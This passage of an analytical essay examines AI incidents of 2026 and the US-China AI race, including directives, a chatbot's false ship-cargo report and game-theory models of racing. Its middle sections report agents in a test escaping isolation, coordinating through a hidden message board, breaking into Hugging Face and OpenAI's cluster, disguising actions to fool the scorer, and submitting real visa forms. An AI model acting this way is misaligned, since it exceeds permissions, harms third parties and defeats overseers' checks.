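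Washington did not tighten its limits on China in response either. On 8 December, less than four weeks after the disclosure, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. Stricter chip controls would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the hackers used Anthropic's model over the internet and needed no advanced chips of their own.

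Anthropic had a better case for chip controls in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The technique, called distillation, is training one model on another's answers. That training requires chips, so fewer chips would limit how much a developer could copy. But Anthropic competes with these companies and had argued for chip controls since at least January 2025, so this too was a new argument for an older proposal.

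### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

In March 2026, Anthropic confirmed leaked details of a new model called Mythos, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no defenders.

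This was a capability surprise rather than a safety incident, because nothing had gone wrong. Unlike Sputnik, the model came from an American company, so it was evidence only of what Chinese developers or criminal groups might be able to do later, and estimates of when could differ by years.

Anthropic argued that other developers would soon build similar models and that attackers would get hold of some of them. It said defenders should have the model first, so that software owners could repair flaws before those attackers could exploit them. The company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

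The value of such a head start depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws the model finds. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still open. Releasing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then look for organisations that have not installed the new one. A large cloud company can install repairs within days, but a small hospital may take months. Restricting the release was still probably safer, because a public release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, though critics can object that a private company decided who counted as a defender.

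The security dilemma is milder here than with missiles. Repairing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects Chinese banks as well as American ones, and threatens only those who had planned to exploit the flaw. The model itself worries a rival more, because an outsider cannot see whether an American agency is using it to repair flaws or to collect them for attacks.

### What the June 2026 directives cite

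President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026 and a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI on 5 June. He named no incident, company or model in the public text of either.

In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave only the general reason that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Most of its measures are defensive. He told officials to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and to make cyber defence tools easier to obtain for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Developers could volunteer to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, and would then choose with officials which partners got early access. Trump also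 told prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to break into computers. GTG-1002 fits that description, but American prosecutors seldom get Chinese state hackers into court.

Mythos Preview very probably influenced this order, though a search for citations alone would miss it. The law firm A&O Shearman writes in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the order followed months of reported debate inside the administration about how much advanced models could accelerate cyber threats. The order's early access for trusted partners is also very close to what Anthropic had arranged in April.

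Part of the plan predated the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to see major new models before and after their release. The order gave a larger role to the National Security Agency, whose director would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. This is sensible in one way, because few other agencies understand hacking as well. But the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that it would use early access only for defence.

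The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) is much closer to a buildup. Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, update their purchasing rules within 120 days and plan new secure computing facilities. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's other main aim as protecting AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation. Trump justified the new policy by saying that competitors were developing military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and let the military become dependent on single vendors.

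The last of these reasons probably refers to a real event, though not a safety incident. Earlier in 2026, Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Transformer reports that a court temporarily halted the designation in March. Trump later told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Hegseth had already demanded in January that new contracts allow "any lawful use", so the dispute strengthened an existing policy.

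Trump came closest to citing a misuse when he referred to "malicious distillation attacks", which Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers of in February. He asked agencies to help companies protect their models against such copying. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, which may discuss incidents that the public text omits. Anthropic and other developers published further reports of state-linked misuse in September 2026, too late to have prompted either directive.

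Neither Trump's directives nor Hegseth's unclassified strategy names China, although each refers to adversaries. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, nonetheless highlights the instruction to adopt military AI faster and Trump's cancellation of the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. A rival can respond to such a policy whether or not an incident prompted it.

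### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

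Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* details CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

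The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who saw the chatbot conversation would probably have asked for the source of its information. But Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in the standard format. Johnson's officials trusted the NSA's faulty translation in much the same way in August 1964.

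People can make this mistake without AI. In 1993 American officials were certain that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemicals for weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched its cargo in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The United States declined to apologise. In 2026 AI made the error quicker and easier. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

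All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding might have ended as the Yinhe affair did, with a search and a bitter diplomatic dispute. But the danger was probably greater in 2026, because American forces were already fighting in the region. In 1999, Chinese officials refused to believe that the United States had bombed their embassy because of old maps, and they would have found it at least as hard to believe that a chatbot had misread a cargo list.

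### Better checks, but not less AI

The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN's questions. A Pentagon official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports but remained committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" and to the "responsible integration of emerging technologies". This general promise included no new rule and no suggestion of using less AI.

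The Hungarian news site 444, summarising CNN's report, writes that officials want to continue because they believe the United States must not fall behind in military AI. Buildups usually rest on this premise without stating it. Even if it is true, it is a reason to keep using AI and has no bearing on whether an analyst should check a chatbot's answer before sending it to armed personnel.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they accused the agencies of putting speed and "experimentation" ahead of proper control of AI. They accepted that AI has appropriate uses in intelligence work but wanted strict standards for it, full access for the investigators and more openness about the findings.

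The senators also cited an American strike in February on a school in Minab, Iran. It killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a summary of CNN's coverage by the Azerbaijani agency Report. The senators pointed to public reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated data. CNN had reported earlier that commanders ignored a warning that their information was badly out of date, and that an inquiry's first findings pointed to old data in the target list. These reports do not establish that AI caused the strike, and outdated databases had contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing without any AI. In both cases, the most direct remedy was to keep the data current and listen to the person who doubted it.

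In the ship incident, the best remedy would have been a rule requiring analysts to check AI answers against the original documents and label any report that AI helped write. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for checking the results. A newer model might have made the error less likely, but readers still would not have known that the report needed checking.

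Trump's June memorandum orders two measures that could help, a training course that covers the limits of current AI and standard methods for testing AI systems, both due by 3 October. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from failures such as malfunctions, attacks and lost data, but none of its public orders uses the term. It is unclear whether the definition would cover the cargo ship, because a chatbot that gives a confident wrong answer may be working as it normally does.

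Supporters of faster adoption can reply that one bad report proves little about such a widely used tool. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. AI may also catch errors that people miss. A program that compared every target with current embassy addresses could have prevented the bombing in Belgrade. But if even one prompt in a million led to a serious error that nobody caught, there would have been tens of such errors in those five months. Without published error rates, neither side can show whether the military makes fewer mistakes with AI than it did before.

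### Defence, offence and limits on China

The table sorts the demands by their purpose and by the event, if any, that their advocates cited in public.

| Demand | Advocate | Event cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI for network defenders | Anthropic | GTG-1002 | Defence |
| Regulation of AI | Senator Murphy | GTG-1002 | Control of developers |
| Early access to the strongest models for defenders | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Defence |
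| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Copying of Claude | Limits on China |
| Shared repair of flaws and early government access | Trump | None | Mainly defence |
| Faster military adoption of AI | Hegseth and Trump | None | Offence and defence |
| $29.5 billion for computing | Pentagon | None | Offence and defence |
| Investigations of AI errors | Three senators | The ship and Minab | Oversight |

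The advocates who cited an incident wanted defence, regulation, oversight or limits on China. Advocates of the programmes that would add most to American offensive power cited no incident and argued instead that the United States was in a race. The table covers only the leading demands in one country, so others may have used these incidents to argue for offensive weapons.

The distinction between defence and offence is also less clear than the table suggests. A data centre in the AI Arsenal could use the same program to look for flaws in American networks and in Chinese ones. Hegseth wanted one of his seven projects to turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years", and another to run simulations so that American forces would stay ahead of opponents that have AI. Both would use much the same models, chips and staff.

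Embarrassment explains part of the silence. The Pentagon could not blame China for an error made by its own analyst's chatbot, and drawing attention to it would have invited questions about Hegseth's hurry. But this doesn't explain why he left out GTG-1002, which had a foreign culprit and American victims. The more likely explanation is that by January 2026 the people he needed to persuade already believed in the race. Truman needed an invasion in 1950 to get money for a plan he had been reluctant to fund, whereas Hegseth had the president's support and money from Congress before he wrote his strategy.

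## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers without being told to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human direction. In the earlier incidents, people made the key decisions. Hackers chose Claude's targets in 2025, and a military analyst decided to trust a chatbot about a ship's cargo. The 2026 break-in involved no rival, so it did not directly support the argument for getting ahead of one. But it led some AI companies to ask for a slower pace of development, and American officials responded by talking about the AI race.

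### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. It did not know whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). For several days, nobody could have disproved a claim that China was behind the attack. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and admitted this the next day.

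According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit weaknesses in software, and were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared company system. They also got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Other agents got into OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by 19 July.

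Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds but took part anyway, while a few agents refused.

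The two reports differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as cheating, with agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. The agents assumed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's scorer did not, so they had no need to attack another company.

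The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. They saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far better access than the Spanish investigators had to the wreck of the Maine. Agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, but only on a small scale, and apparently to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the break-in at OpenAI itself or the company's repairs, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of these.

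An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. When the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the managers who dealt with it did not know what that team had seen. The company rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

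OpenAI had also run these tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, including a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of trouble. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, because engineers had improved the monitor with the July attack in mind, and the next incident may look different. Closer monitoring, better isolation and training agents to stop when a task is impossible would each have made the break-in less likely, and none of them requires a more capable model.

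OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a term used in AI debates for an incident that falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger future danger believable. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

### Other breaches and late disclosures

More disclosures followed, and some concerned events from before July.

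| Company | What its agents did | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | From April | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department | May to August | October |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Probed US government websites | Summer | September |
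| OpenAI | Evaded limits on internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The least harmful of these cases involved visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and submitted that instead. Officials processed none of the applications, and the State Department said the model had never compromised its systems.

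CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Some delay is reasonable because companies need time to detect and understand an incident. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. But the victims of a break-in can't protect themselves until they know about it.

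### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

OpenAI slowed down first, announcing on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the breach of 20 September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models. According to The Wall Street Journal, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

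The shelved release is the best evidence that failures in testing changed a company's timetable. But besides the July incident, OpenAI also cites the capabilities of Astra, which it thought might make severe cyberattacks possible. The pauses were also short. By 19 November, less than eight weeks after the September announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. The commentator Zvi lists both as new models in *AI #195*.

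Employees of AI companies asked for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and by November OpenAI had some, though Zvi describes them as only "somewhat embedded".

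Coordinating the pace of development is much harder than letting evaluators in. Any company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and the leaders have a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both near the front, so rivals had some reason to be suspicious. But both had just admitted serious failures, and OpenAI had given up a release, which would hurt it commercially.

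### An accord and a channel to Beijing

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. He signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding", with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as designed, and to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording matches the summer's breaches so closely that they very probably influenced it.

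The accord covers how AI systems behave and did not commit the companies that signed it to train or release them more slowly. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes Trump as saying at the same meeting that the United States had "a very big lead" and was going to keep it. That week he also repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to inform each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks on AI, with another round due by November.

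If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Beijing would have seen an attack coming from American computers, and might have been as suspicious as it was after the Belgrade bombing. The channel would have mattered a great deal, but officials in Washington could not have explained the attack before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know what had happened. The government can warn Beijing only after a company notices and reports an incident, so the channel depends on how well American companies report their failures.

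### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump did not want AI development to slow down. He has said the real danger is losing to China and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, he argues that more regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the AI leaders' warnings about existential risks alarmist and said the companies had to accept responsibility.

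On 4 October, the Sunday after he met the executives, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that under its charter the Force must also review the risks of AI and how companies report hacks and breaches, but that managing those risks is left mainly to the industry. The Force has 120 days, which Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when members adopted the charter, so they end on 12 February 2027.

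The Force first acted on an incident when Anthropic's visa applications prompted it to tell AI companies to report and correct rogue behaviour immediately, as *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports. Gold calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The applications had done far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but they targeted a government website, and by October a body existed to respond to such incidents.

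At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It also set up three committees, on reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during training.

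Clayton went somewhat further on 17 October, citing the visa applications as an example of why the Force is considering compulsory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). He also said the government should know about each step the companies take, but without "holding people back".

When the Force met again on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other essential businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. A law already protects companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December.

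Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, is designing the system through which AI companies will report incidents. This is a defensible choice because the Pentagon has experience with cyberattacks. But Michael will be collecting reports of failures in products that his own department wants to adopt quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that in May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The plans also concern reports from AI companies, so they might not cover an error by the military's own staff, like the one about the Chinese cargo ship.

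The government has little capacity to check models itself. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the federal testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The Pentagon's latest request for AI computing is nearly 3,000 times the centre's budget. More money for the centre would be an obvious sign that the breaches had persuaded the administration to examine new models more closely.

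The Justice Department has concentrated on other people's misuse of AI. It set up a task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the task force is meant to protect American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, international criminals, and people or companies that break the law. The last group might include a company whose agents hack somebody without being told to. Foreign states and criminal gangs were not involved in the summer's breaches, although GTG-1002 gave prosecutors a separate reason to worry about them.

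### The next Congress

Opponents of Trump's policy gained many seats in the midterm elections of November 2026. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. He ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the result. But he thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress.

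Wiblin wants Congress to slow the AI race but doubts it has the votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, even a united Democratic party would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He therefore looks to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to veto, as a way to fund the federal testing centre. That bill already pays for the military's AI, and the centre would check AI companies.

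He also expects majorities in both parties to support tighter limits on chip sales to China and a law requiring companies to protect their models against Chinese theft. He hopes that chip controls would strengthen the American position in negotiations over an AI treaty. They may, but neither measure would have stopped the agents that OpenAI, an American company, was running in its own tests. Both proposals had supporters long before July. A Congress alarmed by the breaches might find it easier to pass measures against China than to agree on rules for American companies, even though those rules would do more to prevent another breach.

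### How the calls for restraint looked from China

Some in China charged that the calls for a slowdown serve to hold the country back. The charge has some basis, since a slowdown that began while American companies were ahead would tend to preserve their lead, and Anthropic had long argued for keeping advanced chips from China. A Chinese official who remembered this could reasonably read Amodei's essay as a friendlier version of the same policy.

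The charge that a slowdown is mainly a way to hold China back fits the rest of the evidence less well. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators without asking China to do anything in return. Trump, who is determined to stay ahead of China, opposed a slowdown, though he would have had a strong reason to support it if the charge were true. But a mistaken suspicion can still influence policy, and Trump's talk of keeping a very big lead gave Chinese officials little reason to drop their suspicion.

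Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, remarked that Chinese developers may need to speed up to feel the risks. He has a point, because people take a danger more seriously once they have experienced it. OpenAI learned how its agents would cooperate only by running very capable ones, and it tightened its controls only after the attack. However, much of what it learned is now public. A Chinese developer can read the two reports and add monitors to its own tests without first building a model that breaks into someone else's servers. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would gain from faster AI development in China.

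Chinese officials have also addressed the risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is the latest version of guidance first issued in 2024. The 2024 version already listed the possibility of humans losing control of AI, so concern about this in China predates the American breaches of 2026. Like the White House accord, the framework is compatible with fast development.

### Reasons to build and reasons not to stop

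American officials mostly used the AI race as a reason not to slow down, and did not present the breaches as a reason to build more powerful AI. On 30 September, before Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton rejected a pause in an interview described in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He argued that the United States would be unwise to back away while other countries continued. He did not deny that AI could do harm, but he thought existing laws could deal with it. He compared AI to aviation, which the United States had promoted and made safer at the same time. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because American aviation became safer under compulsory inspections and independent accident investigations, whereas the accord with the AI companies is voluntary.

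In October, Clayton came closer to using risk as a reason for more capability. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," he told The Wall Street Journal, referring particularly to risks from adversaries. Xu, on the other side of the race, similarly argued that a country has to move quickly to deal with the dangers of AI. If officials in both countries believe this, each new danger gives both a reason to go faster.

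Clayton's position has some merit. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. If American companies stopped for long, the next breakout might involve a developer that discloses less. Defenders also need capable AI, as Anthropic argued in April. In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a programme that uses advanced AI for cyber defence. Trump had already ordered such work in June, so the programme can be explained without the attack on Hugging Face.

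But the country that leads in AI is also the first to face new failures. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face because they were unusually capable and persistent, and a more capable model with the same weak safeguards could have done more damage. In emphasizing adversaries, Clayton also left out that the summer's breaches came from American companies' own testing and training.

Trump's confidence in the American lead weakens the case against short pauses. If the lead is very big, companies can spend a few weeks improving their safeguards, as OpenAI did in August, without losing it. A general slowdown lasting a year or more would be a harder choice, because it would depend on how far behind Chinese developers are and whether they would slow down too. Trump's remark about a very big lead doesn't establish either.

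It is too early to tell from budgets whether the breaches led to a buildup. The Pentagon requested the money for its AI Arsenal before the attack on Hugging Face. The fiscal year 2028 defence budget is the first that officials can prepare entirely with the attack in mind. Presidents normally send their budgets to Congress in February, the same month the Force's 120 days run out.

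## Would an AI warning slow a race or speed it?

Budgets don't yet show how the breaches of 2026 affected the AI race, but economists, philosophers and campaigners have predicted how a warning would affect it. Some use game theory, in which each side makes its best move given what it expects the other to do. Their models give different results on whether a more frightening danger slows a race or speeds it up, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when one side waits.

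### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the bleakest prediction. In his model, which he first circulated in December 2025, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The leader is the state that deploys first, at a cost of I. With probability π its system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise the system escapes control, and both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

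- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so the loss cancels out when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however severe the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

The size of the catastrophe, D, does affect whether leading is worth anything, because the leader expects a gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. When V falls between the two thresholds, a state is in what Tan calls the suicide region, where it expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more if its rival deploys first. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger.

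Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so fear of destruction is only a reason not to strike. In the AGI race he describes, a state that waits is still exposed to whatever its rival deploys.

So far a warning makes no difference to the wish to lead. That changes if a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's. For a race in which the winner takes everything, Tan's equation 7 gives the value of V above which such a state prefers to deploy first:

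V* = [I − D × (π own − π rival)] / π own

If the state's own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D lowers V*, so the state deploys sooner. If D is large enough, V* falls below zero and the state would deploy an AI of no economic value just to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls the term D × (π own − π rival) the "saviour premium". He finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Jay Clayton made a similar point when he said that being first would help America deal with the risks. Tan concludes that a warning shot alone would not stop the race and would accelerate it if the racers trusted their own safety work more than their rivals'.

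He sees support for his model in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up AI development while experts warned of extinction. This is weak evidence, because both countries had commercial and military reasons to speed up, and if their leaders didn't believe the experts, they would not have thought D had risen.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simplified example shows how the effect of a warning depends on each side's view of its own safety. Suppose a state that races gains 10 if no catastrophe follows, a state that comes second gains nothing, and each side loses D if there is a catastrophe. A state that waits lets its rival race alone. After a warning, everyone believes that D is 300 rather than 100.

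| Own risk | Rival's risk | D | Racing | Waiting | Advantage of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 100 | −1 | −15 | 14 |
| 10% | 15% | 300 | −21 | −45 | 24 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | −1 | −10 | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 300 | −21 | −30 | 9 |
| 15% | 10% | 100 | −6.5 | −10 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 10% | 300 | −36.5 | −30 | −6.5 |

In the first row, racing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and waiting is worth −0.15 × 100 = −15, so racing has an advantage of 14. The warning increases the safer state's incentive to race, doesn't change the incentives of evenly matched states, and makes waiting the better choice for the more dangerous state. But each state judges its own safety. If both believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, yet both see the advantage of racing grow from 14 to 24.

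A halt that both sides can verify is worth 0 to each. For a state with a 10 per cent risk of its own, racing is worth 4 when D is 50, −1 when D is 100 and −21 when D is 300, so the state prefers to race in the first case and to halt in the other two. A warning can therefore make a joint halt the best outcome for both states and also strengthen their reasons to race if they expect no halt.

Most importantly, the example leaves out that an accident also changes estimates of how *likely* a catastrophe is. Suppose a breach at an American company raises Washington's estimate of its own risk from 10 to 20 per cent, while its estimate for China stays at 15. The advantage of racing falls from 14 to 3 when D is 100, and to −7 when D is 300. The breaches of 2026 happened at American companies, so they should have shaken American confidence at least as much as they raised fears of China. Officials could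 avoid this conclusion by assuming that Chinese developers are even worse. If both estimates rise by ten points, the advantage falls only from 14 to 13.

The example also leaves out the cost of building the system and the chance of losing a race that both sides enter. It has no third competitor, and neither side can slow down without stopping or cheat on a halt. Some of these omissions, especially the last two, matter more than the exact numbers.

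### When cutting corners is a choice

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), supports a more hopeful prediction, although it was not designed to study warnings. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

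The teams also have an "enmity" level, e, between 0 and 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and μ equal to 1, a disaster is 50 per cent likely with two teams and 80 per cent likely with five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case eliminates the risk.

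The value of a disaster is always 0 in this model, so a warning that a disaster would be worse has to be represented as a change in enmity, e, which measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. With the payoffs from the illustration, e equals 10/(10 + D), which falls as D rises. If a frightening warning raises D from 0 to 10, e drops from 1 to 0.5, and the two teams become more careful, moving from a 50 per cent chance of disaster to none.

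The two models give opposite results because only the older one lets a team decide how much risk to take. A team that cuts corners and wins has made a disaster more likely, so the worse the disaster would be, the more reason it has to be careful. Tan's states choose only whether to deploy before the other, and at any given moment the system is equally dangerous whoever deploys it, unless one state believes it is safer. Real developers make both kinds of choice. OpenAI could have monitored its July tests more closely without leaving the race, and a warning can plausibly improve that kind of decision even if it has no effect on who wants to be first.

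### Whether both sides can stop

Tan's result also depends on what each state expects of the other. Inside the suicide region, deploying has negative value by definition, so a state that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. Tan's states deploy because each assumes the other will. He acknowledges a contrary result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, who found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, while his states are already racing. The distinction is fair, but a race that has begun can still slow down, as the short pauses of 2026 showed.

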